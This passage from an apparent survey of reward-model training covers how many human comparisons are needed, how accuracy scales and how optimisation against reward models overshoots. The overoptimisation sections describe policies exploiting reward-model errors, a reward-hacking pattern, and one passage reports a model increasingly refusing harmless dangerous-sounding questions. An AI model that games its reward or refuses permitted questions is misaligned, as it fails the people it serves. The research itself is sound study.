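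Three to five people judged each pair independently. The team averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. They also dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the sample. This left 7,118 comparisons, 6,766 of them for training. The filters raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of that rise is automatic, since removing disputed pairs raises agreement. The dataset also took more labelling than its final size suggests. It began as roughly 10,000 pairs, most with at least three judgements, for a total of about 30,000 judgements.

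The NVIDIA team trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on the first version of RewardBench. The table compares them with the same model without this training, which read each pair of responses and picked one as better.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, names the better response | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
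| Trained to name the better response | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Scalar, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scalar, best version | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best version ranked first among more than 140 reward models in October 2024. It was trained on the helpfulness ratings as well as the comparisons, with the comparisons weighted by strength of preference. But the base model, which Meta had developed using reward models, already scored 84% before training on any of these comparisons. When the task stayed the same, the labels added 6 points. They added nothing on Chat, which pairs a good response with a bad one, and about 10 points on Chat-Hard, where the difference is subtler.

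Careful labelling seems to have mattered more than the number of labels. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA cite earlier results in which Llama-3-70B models scored no more than 60% on Chat-Hard after training on any of three noisier datasets, but more than 80% after training on HelpSteer2. One of the noisier datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, has about 170,000 comparisons. The written explanations were less useful. A model trained to write an explanation before its verdict scored 88.1 overall, while one trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0.

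A small dataset can also support reinforcement learning. With the best reward model, NVIDIA raised the same Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, from 55.7 to 85.0. Another language model judged the responses, which also became about a quarter longer, so it is hard to say how much better people would find them.

Later work supports this, although it relies less on human labels or does not measure reward-model accuracy directly. *GFRIEND* (2025) trained generative reward models on about 3,000 comparisons from a set of 80,000. These models beat those trained by other methods on the same amount of data, and in some tests matched or beat public reward models trained on a full dataset. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), 5,000 to 10,000 carefully selected comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 chosen at random or by several older methods. Those policies learned directly from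 comparisons judged by a language model, without a separate reward model. Selecting the comparisons also required generating and scoring many candidate responses in advance, so the method saves labelling more than computing.

A very small reward model can be useful if people use only its clearest preference labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models of 125 million and 500 million parameters on part of a human-labelled dataset and used them to label the rest. They then trained larger policies on only the 30% of those pairs with the widest margins, and these policies did better than ones trained on human labels for all the remaining pairs. A reward model again judged the policies, and each result came from a single run. The small models were trained on tens of thousands of human labels, so this is not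 evidence about the first few thousand.

### What the summarisation models had learned

Stiennon and colleagues constructed pairs of summaries that differed in one known way and counted how often their reward models scored the better one higher. Unlike a benchmark average, this test shows which differences a reward model detects. Their models were trained on up to 64,000 comparisons, so a model trained on a few thousand would probably miss most of the differences that theirs missed.

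In the hardest of these tests, labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other people judged both versions without knowing which was edited. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that people preferred it. When the edit shortened the summary, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

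Stiennon and colleagues give a fuller breakdown in an appendix, where the figures differ slightly. When an edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred the improved version 89.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for people. The averages imply that about three-quarters of the edits added length, so the reward model's overall figure is close to the human one despite a large gap on the rest. People also preferred the shortening edits less often than the lengthening ones, but the difference was larger for the reward model. Labellers' own taste for length is a separate problem.

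Other pairs used artificial errors:

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | People's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Human-written summary | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Title of the post | The same title, twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

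Swapping the roles in a summary changes only a few words, for example so that the writer becomes the one who ended a relationship. The reward models still detected the swap, probably because language models learn to track who did what to whom in pretraining. Swapping the roles also makes the summary false, and labellers had instructions to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post.

The added question tests for a shortcut. The posts came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, so the question did not belong. The smaller model still preferred the version with the question about two-thirds of the time. It may have learned that good summaries often end with a question, because many other Reddit posts do ask for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but its accuracy was close to chance when the worse summary was the title written twice.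 The smaller model did much better on that test. A larger base model therefore does not remove every shortcut and can introduce a new one.

### Whether the score depends on the question

A reward model should score how well a response answers its particular prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested this with *contrasting instructions*, pairs of prompts with similar wording but different correct responses. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Given the subtractive prompt, the reward model should score cyan, magenta and yellow higher than red, green and blue.

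Reward models built on LLaMA-7B chose correctly 53.6% of the time, averaged over four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy ranged from 47.7% on summaries to 60.1% on paraphrases. People scored 82.8%, although that is based on a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples. Training one model on all four datasets did not help.

The researchers also reversed the test, checking whether the reward model scored a response higher with its own prompt than with the similar one. It did so 49.4% of the time, against 81.7% for people. This is weaker evidence of a failure to understand, because scores for different prompts can't be compared directly. But that doesn't explain the 53.6% result, which comes from comparing two responses to the same prompt.

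A likely explanation is that both responses in a training comparison answer the same prompt, so both are usually on topic. A reward model can then reduce its loss a good deal by scoring general quality, and few comparisons train it to check a response against the exact wording of the prompt. The summarisation models could tell a post's own title from a random one because the two have almost nothing in common, while the two colour prompts differ in little more than one word. Shen and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited what their models could learn. They tried replacing words in the training responses with synonyms and averaging each score with those of similar training examples, which together raised the result only from 53.6% to 57.3%.

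Newer reward models have a related weakness. *RMGAP* (2026) uses sets of responses written in different styles and pairs each response with a prompt that its style suits best. In one example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 8 billion parameters averaged 68% and 70%, and an earlier Skywork model averaged 65%. Even models trained on 26 million comparisons often failed to score the requested style highest. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the earlier test varied content rather than style.

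Developers can run a similar check on their own reward models with the procedure in *Poolwise* (2026). It scores each response with its original prompt, then with random prompts, very similar prompts, prompts of the same length and rewordings of the original. A reward model that takes proper account of the prompt should give the response a lower score with a similar prompt that requires a different answer, and about the same score with a reworded version of the original.

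### Early and late lessons

The *WorldPM* training run shows the order in which a reward model learns some of these distinctions. The team split held-out pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won the vote. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. At this stage, it chose the longer answer more often than the voters did. Accuracy on the longer-wins pairs then stayed about level, while accuracy on the shorter-wins pairs rose slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each training step used 10,000 comparisons, so even this early stage used far more data than a small project has.

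A reward model learns to favour length first because length is easy to measure and usually predicts which response people preferred. If the longer response wins in three-quarters of 3,000 comparisons, the model has only the other 750 from which to learn that people wanted something other than length, and some of those labels will be mistakes. It has even fewer useful examples for distinctions that almost never decide a comparison, such as whether a response answers the given prompt or a nearly identical one.

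More comparisons help with some of these distinctions at any model size. In the *WorldPM* run, models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters all became steadily better at spotting planted factual errors and well-written answers that missed the point. On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, improvement depended on the base model. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of these tests as the data grew, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any, even after 15 million pairs.

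With a capable base model, a reward model can therefore learn from a few thousand careful comparisons to reject responses that are off topic, contradict their source or are plainly worse. It is unlikely to learn from so few to judge correctly when the better response is shorter, when a small change in the prompt changes the right answer, or when the base model cannot follow the reasoning. Labels on easy pairs seem to add little, since the Chat scores in NVIDIA's experiment did not change. A small budget is probably better spent on pairs where the obvious cues favour the wrong response, with several people judging each pair because mistakes are more likely there.

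## How accuracy rises with more comparisons

### About one point per doubling

Once a reward model has enough comparisons to learn anything useful, adding more keeps raising its held-out accuracy, but each gain of the same size takes more data than the one before. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

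A constant gain per doubling means that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, n:

accuracy(n) ≈ accuracy(8,000) + 1.1 × log₂(n / 8,000)

The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons add about 3.3 points of accuracy. Buying another 1,000 comparisons adds about 0.19 points for a developer who already has 8,000, but only about 0.025 for one who has 64,000. At a fixed price per label, each further point therefore costs the second developer roughly eight times as much.

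At 1.1 points per doubling, gaining five more points of accuracy would take about 4.5 doublings, or about 23 times the data. The table extends both trends from 64,000 comparisons.

| Gain in accuracy | Comparisons needed | Or parameters multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 120,000 | 1.5 |
| 2 points | 230,000 | 2.2 |
| 3 points | 420,000 | 3.2 |
| 5 points | 1.5 million | 7 |
| 10 points | 35 million | 47 |

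The original training set had already taken thousands of hours of labelling, so the project could not have collected 1.5 million comparisons. Enlarging the model required less labelling, since doubling its size raised accuracy as much as tripling the data. However, a larger model uses more compute every time it scores a response.

The lower rows of the table are unlikely to be accurate. The measurements span only three doublings of the data, and accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, because labellers disagree and no model can predict the random part of their choices. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person, so part of the five points may have been unattainable.

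### From summaries to conversations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) repeated the measurement on chat. The main dataset had about 140,000 comparisons. In roughly 96,000, people asked the model for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other 44,000, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The team trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for a single epoch, so no comparison was repeated. The accuracy at each point in training is therefore roughly what a model can reach with that many comparisons, and one run gives a whole curve of accuracy against data volume.

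Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and model size. The trend was more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the mixture, and it was more complicated on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict. A model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, so the effect of a new batch depends on which kind of comparison it contains.

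Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches for its 2023 Llama 2 chat models, and trained reward models of several sizes on the growing total. Larger reward models did better with similar amounts of data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended. This is good evidence that accuracy keeps rising well past 64,000 comparisons. However, it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the added data, because the responses being compared also changed from week to week as Meta's chat models improved.

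Despite the large volume of training data, Meta's final helpfulness model was right on only 63% of pairs in the company's own helpfulness test. It was right on 81% of pairs where labellers had called one response significantly better, and on 55% where they saw almost no difference. The mix of easy and hard pairs in a test can therefore change accuracy far more than doubling the data does. For this reason, accuracies from different datasets are little help in judging which project had enough comparisons. It is more useful to measure how much accuracy rises on one fixed test as data is added, which a developer can estimate by training on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data.

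### Fifteen million forum votes

Public votes allow tests at a scale that paid labelling rarely reaches. Wang and colleagues made the 15 million comparisons for *WorldPM* by randomly pairing answers to the same Stack Exchange question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred. If the asker had accepted an answer, the researchers counted that as an extra upvote. They then tracked the loss on other test sets during training.

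The steady improvement at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers followed a *power law*, which means that each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same fraction. On tests with checkable answers, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve at all with the same additional votes. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at judging simple programs and at checking whether responses followed instructions, but its loss rose on a harder coding test and on graduate-level science questions.

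Wang and colleagues used three tests of preference itself: votes from Arena, the careful labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. As the models trained on more comparisons, the loss on all three tests soon levelled off or began to rise, at every model size.

Style explains part of the failure. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, while the Arena voters and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers. When the researchers corrected for length, lists, headings and bold type, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on both human-labelled tests. Even after this correction, more data brought no improvement. The researchers leave the reason as an open question, but suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the test labellers differ in other tastes too.

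A further experiment supports this. The researchers used successive versions of the 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 responses, and had language models judge the winners on two chat benchmarks. Results peaked after 600,000 comparisons on AlpacaEval but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard. Only the Arena Hard judge had instructions to value concise answers. The amount of data needed therefore depends partly on whose preferences the developer is trying to predict.

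Late in training, the loss also rose on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game, because the model increasingly favoured refusing them. The model's performance on truly harmful requests improved and then levelled off.

The source of the votes mattered as well. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites:

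| Source | RewardBench | RMB | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 76.7 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 66.1 | 60.2 |

RMB is a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. On the first two tests, the best and worst sources differ by more than 15 points. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues found, a gain that large would take about 14 doublings of the number of comparisons. When the researchers dropped the Quora pairs whose votes contradicted an existing reward model, accuracy rose on every benchmark. The same filter improved accuracy much less for Stack Exchange, probably because its votes were already cleaner.

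### How Skywork reached 26 million pairs

Skywork AI, a Chinese company, built a much larger dataset around this kind of filtering. It started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public datasets, over 99% of them with prompts or responses written by language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the team turned them into training data:

1. **Describing the pairs.** The team set aside a first pool, which included every pair that people had originally labelled. For each pair in it, language models recorded the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed and how to judge it.
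2. **Checking by hand.** Fewer than 20 annotators judged a sample under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code, but the final decision was theirs.
3. **Finding weak spots.** The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair that it ranked wrongly or with little confidence, they retrieved similar pairs from the pool.
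4. **Labelling by example.** Several language models judged each retrieved pair, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt. The team combined repeated votes from each model, then combined the models' verdicts.
5. **Repeating.** Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.
6. **Filtering the rest.** For the remaining tens of millions, the team trained a second reward model on human-checked pairs only. A pair survived if its existing label agreed with this model and also with either the best reward model so far or the language-model judges. No person read these pairs.

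The filter kept 26 million pairs and rejected 14 million. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, which suggests around 100,000 judgements, or one for every 260 pairs kept.

An experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, tested the effects of quantity and curation separately. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the initial 80,000 or so did not improve the reward model. When the team added only pairs that had passed the checks, accuracy rose steadily, with the largest gain in the last stage, when the volume was greatest. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

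Wrong labels in the pairs the team rejected may explain this. The team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and added them back, which raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. People who checked a sample of the swaps agreed with 92% of them. If the sample was representative, many of the public labels were reversed, and doubling such a dataset adds wrong labels along with right ones.

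Pooling public datasets had a similar problem. A model trained on nearly all the popular ones averaged 68.9, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4.

### What the human labels contributed

Language models labelled nearly all the pairs, but their labels helped little without human guidance. In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-checked examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 over their unaided labelling. The small gain from unaided labels makes it unlikely that the reward model was merely copying the judgement of stronger language models.

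The annotators' tools mattered too. In another test, reward models started from an average of 71.0:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new human curation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with the notes on each pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 |

When the team trained on each group of pairs before curation, the results differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the groups could therefore explain the first gain, but the last gain is too large for that.

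The team also measured how often different methods reproduced the human-checked labels. On objective questions, language models matched 75% of the labels alone and 93% with human guidance and similar examples. People working without language models matched 81%. This comparison favours the assisted methods, because the annotators who made the reference labels had also used language models. On subjective questions, the guided models matched 84%.

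*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that a human judgement costs $0.10 to $0.70. For planning, it suggests $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided language-model label and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels or a mix of 50,000 human labels, 250,000 guided labels and 1.25 million filtered pairs. The mix gives about 15 times as many comparisons, with the human labels still serving as the standard for the rest. The paper suggests stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than a set amount, such as 0.3 points.

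The method may underrepresent matters of taste. About three-quarters of the pairs in the first pool had objective answers, and annotators prioritised clear cases. The team acknowledges that a filter that keeps pairs on which models agree also tends to remove unusual but legitimate tastes.

Even so, accuracy on Arena votes rose to 77.3% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The best earlier open model in the comparison scored 64.2%. Curated data improved accuracy on the kind of test where adding Stack Exchange votes had stopped helping. Labels from Arena voters may be part of the reason. Of the public datasets that Skywork tested separately, a set of 100,000 Arena votes gave the highest accuracy on Arena votes, 69.4%, although its average across all seven benchmarks was 61.7.

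### Why the raw count misleads

Two datasets with the same number of comparisons can contain very different amounts of information, partly because comparisons from one conversation share a topic, a labeller and much of their text. In Bai and colleagues' data, a conversation typically gave about four comparisons, so the 140,000 comparisons came from roughly 35,000 conversations.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of clustering. If each cluster has m items and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for copies, then n items are worth about

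n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four comparisons per conversation and ρ at 0.3, a value picked only for illustration, 140,000 comparisons are worth about 74,000. The formula was designed for averages rather than neural networks, but the scale is informative: the loss is nearly a full doubling, or about one point of accuracy at Stiennon and colleagues' rate. Repetition can also inflate the measured accuracy. If comparisons from one conversation fall on both sides of the split between training and test data, the model has already seen much of what it is tested on.

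Pairs of near-identical responses add even less. The Skywork team removed exact duplicates but also found many pairs in which both responses asked the user to clarify a vague request, in different words. Annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, give a mathematical reason to prefer clear choices. They study *regret*, the true quality lost on average by picking the response that the reward model scores highest instead of the best one. With N comparisons, their upper limit on regret shrinks roughly as

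N^(−s / (3 − 2α))

Here s depends on how smoothly true quality varies and how many numbers describe the input, and α measures how clearly people prefer the best response. α ranges from 0, where a clear preference isn't guaranteed, to nearly 1, where the preference is clear almost everywhere. If s is 0.3, halving the limit takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons when α is 0, and about 10 times as many when α is close to 1. The formula gives a worst case, and s becomes tiny for inputs as complex as text, so developers can't use the formula to work out how many labels to buy. But it does show that unclear preferences can slow learning as well as add noise.

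It is hard to tell from forum votes how clearly one answer beats another, because a large gap in votes may mean that one answer was much better or only that many people visited the page. Wang and colleagues grouped pairs of Stack Exchange answers by the size of this gap. Training on pairs with a gap of 11 or more gave an accuracy of 85.2% on RewardBench, against 79.9% for gaps of one or two. On RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors, the large-gap pairs gave the lower accuracy, 71.1% against 75.2%.

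Sampling a wider range of topics also made little difference. Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange group, has many questions on a few popular subjects. When Wang and colleagues sampled more from the rare ones, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.8% on RewardBench and fell from 74.9% to 73.6% on RM-Bench. This result concerns only topics, and a dataset that covers every subject can still contain few examples of, say, a confident answer with one false step. Including more kinds of errors in the responses may matter more than including more topics in the prompts.

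### Comparisons go out of date

Comparisons also become less useful as the policy changes, as happened in Pong when all the labels came from early play. Bai and colleagues measured this effect for chat, collecting data in three phases. The first used an early model. The second used best-of-N, usually with 16 samples, to obtain better responses. In the third, they updated the policy with reinforcement learning about once a week and collected comparisons of its newest responses. A reward model trained on data from all three phases was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first phase, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so accuracy can fall on new data even while the reward model is improving.

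The team then tested the effect of newer comparisons while holding the amount of data constant. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 first-phase comparisons and another on an even mixture of about 15,000 from each phase, then trained a policy against each with the same settings. People clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model, so newer comparisons helped more than the same number of additional old ones.

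The experiment doesn't show exactly why the newer comparisons were better. Their responses were higher in quality and closer to what the policy would write during training. Bai and colleagues point out that the labellers had probably improved too. Whichever of these mattered most, it is safer for a developer to spread a labelling budget over several rounds than to spend it all on the first policy's outputs.

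Fresh data can become too narrow because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. Meta likewise drew the two responses in a pair from different model variants and varied the sampling randomness.

### Choosing which pairs to label

If some comparisons improve a reward model more than others, a developer can try to choose them before paying for labels, which is called *active selection*. A simple rule is to label the pairs for which the current model's predicted chance of each response winning is closest to 50%. If the model's probabilities are correct, a label carries one bit of information on average when each response has a 50% chance of winning, but only about 0.29 bits when one response has a 95% chance.

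The weakness of this rule is that a reward model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The model may fail to detect something that any careful reader would notice, or careful readers may themselves disagree. The most useful pairs are likely to be the first kind, where careful readers agree but the model can't yet predict their choice.

Skywork's search for weak spots comes close to this, because it starts from pairs with a human-checked answer. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice, the search retrieves

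- 8 similar pairs when p is 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, when p is higher.

The search therefore adds eight new pairs for a mistake, three for a correct prediction made with 0.7 confidence, and one for a correct prediction at 0.95. The published tests don't isolate the effect of this search. The 0.9-point gain came from giving the labelling models similar examples, which is a separate use of retrieval.

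*ActiveUltraFeedback* gives a clearer measure of the savings, since its selection method cut the number of labels by a factor of six to twelve. However, it trained its policies without a separate reward model, so the savings may be smaller when training one.

Another approach, from Qiu, Zeng and colleagues' *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (2025), generates responses as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a piece of text, and each path from the root to a tip is a complete response. The policy writes one response, then repeatedly returns to an earlier point and writes a different continuation until every branching point has the planned number of branches. Labellers compare randomly drawn pairs of complete responses.

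With two branches at each point and three pieces of text per response, the tree produces eight complete responses from 14 pieces, where eight separate responses would need 24. The main benefit, though, is more informative labels. Qiu and colleagues treat a reward model as linking responses through chains of comparisons and similarities. If A beat B, and B resembles C, the model learns something about how A compares with C. Each link adds uncertainty, so shorter chains give better estimates. Responses that share a beginning have a known connection, which can shorten the chains.

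In Qiu and colleagues' theory, the tree reduces uncertainty by a factor of up to the order of log n / log log n, where n is the number of comparisons. This factor grows very slowly, rising by only about a quarter between 10,000 comparisons and a million. In experiments on three language tasks, the method won 65% of the time on average against the alternatives, where 50% would mean no difference. Qiu and colleagues also report that it reduces the amount of data people have to label.

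A possible drawback of tree-structured pairs is that two responses sharing most of their text will often have similar representations, and Xie and colleagues found that such pairs produce small training steps. Random pairing limits the problem. In the eight-response tree, four of the seven possible partners for any response diverge from it at the first piece, and only one shares all but the last piece.

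## How much optimisation the comparisons can support

### What held-out accuracy misses

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model orders typical responses, usually from the same sources as its training data. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning are more demanding uses of the scores because they favour the highest-scoring responses. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a wider search finds more responses of both kinds.

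Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one bad response in 1,000. A random pair includes such a response only 0.2% of the time, so the flaw lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But best-of-16 sampling selects one about 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

Gao and colleagues report a case in which a reward model with 12 million parameters chose among a policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples it picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23. From 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90. The gold reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, though. With 30,000 samples, the small model picked an answer about a pothole that the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

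Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still select different responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They trained five reward models from each copy on the same human comparisons. On summaries, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also gave a winner a much lower score than the model that had picked it, so the disagreements were not just between near-equal responses.

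Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simplified policy, that for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model with the higher accuracy can raise true quality much more slowly than one with the lower. The slower model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy currently writes, so reinforcement learning gets little signal about which to favour.

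### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation continues. They trained reward models of every size on 90,000 comparisons each, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one while scoring its responses with the gold model.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N:

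KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

It is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beyond small N, each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many samples. The gain in gold score, R, followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.)

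The gain from best-of-N peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, equals zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 and the gain is 1.0. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5, where the KL divergence is 25, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-N therefore tends to need more computing than is available before it does serious harm.

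Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. The gain falls to zero once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at up to N = 60,000, where it still held. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

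The fall in true quality requires errors that get worse as the search moves away from the training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random error alone only shrinks the gain. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to the errors that worsen with distance, and the shortfall in α to random error.

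Reinforcement learning and best-of-N need different KL budgets. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect its reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. It only made the policy stop sooner, as ending training early would, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

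### What moved the peak

Larger reward models supported more optimisation. For best-of-N, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, while β fell as the models grew. The researchers could use these trends to predict the best gold score achievable with a reward model of a given size.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, once the dataset exceeded about 2,000. But α and β changed less regularly as the data grew, so Gao and colleagues could not give a formula for the effect of data. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached it with more parameters or more data. If so, a developer could make up for fewer comparisons with a larger reward model, or the reverse.

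Policy size made less difference than expected. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy rose less than that of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started higher, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing law. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

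√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits how much optimisation the comparisons can support. If the dataset is large but the policy stays close to its starting point, K is the limit, and the policy can't use all the information in the data. If the dataset is small, log M is the limit, and the data can't support a policy that moves far.

Their proof uses a stripped-down model of the problem. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. Somebody picks M pairs to compare without knowing the qualities or the prompt. The starting policy chooses among the relevant responses without any information about quality, and the optimised policy may use the comparisons but may move only K away on average. Its gain then satisfies

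gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately.

**The KL limit.** Under the starting policy, the quality of the chosen response is simply a normal draw. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Raising t shrinks the first term and increases the second. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and sum to σ√(2K). This is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw at the start of their curves.

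**The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields average quality. At best, the policy picks the best of the 2pM. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows slowly with n. It is 1.5σ above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000. It is never more than σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which gives the second limit.

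To show that the upper limit is informative, Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes close to it. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. With 3,000 comparisons, this covers 77 responses and reveals their complete order. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of at most e^K relevant responses from the ranked ones and picks the best. Choosing the best of s responses instead of a random one uses at most log s of KL divergence, so the policy stays within its budget. Its gain is about σ√(2 log s).

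The construction ranks only √(2M) responses, whereas the upper limit allows for 2M. But the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so for large datasets the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, because the method then ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it won, and the labelling mistakes average out as the number of responses grows.

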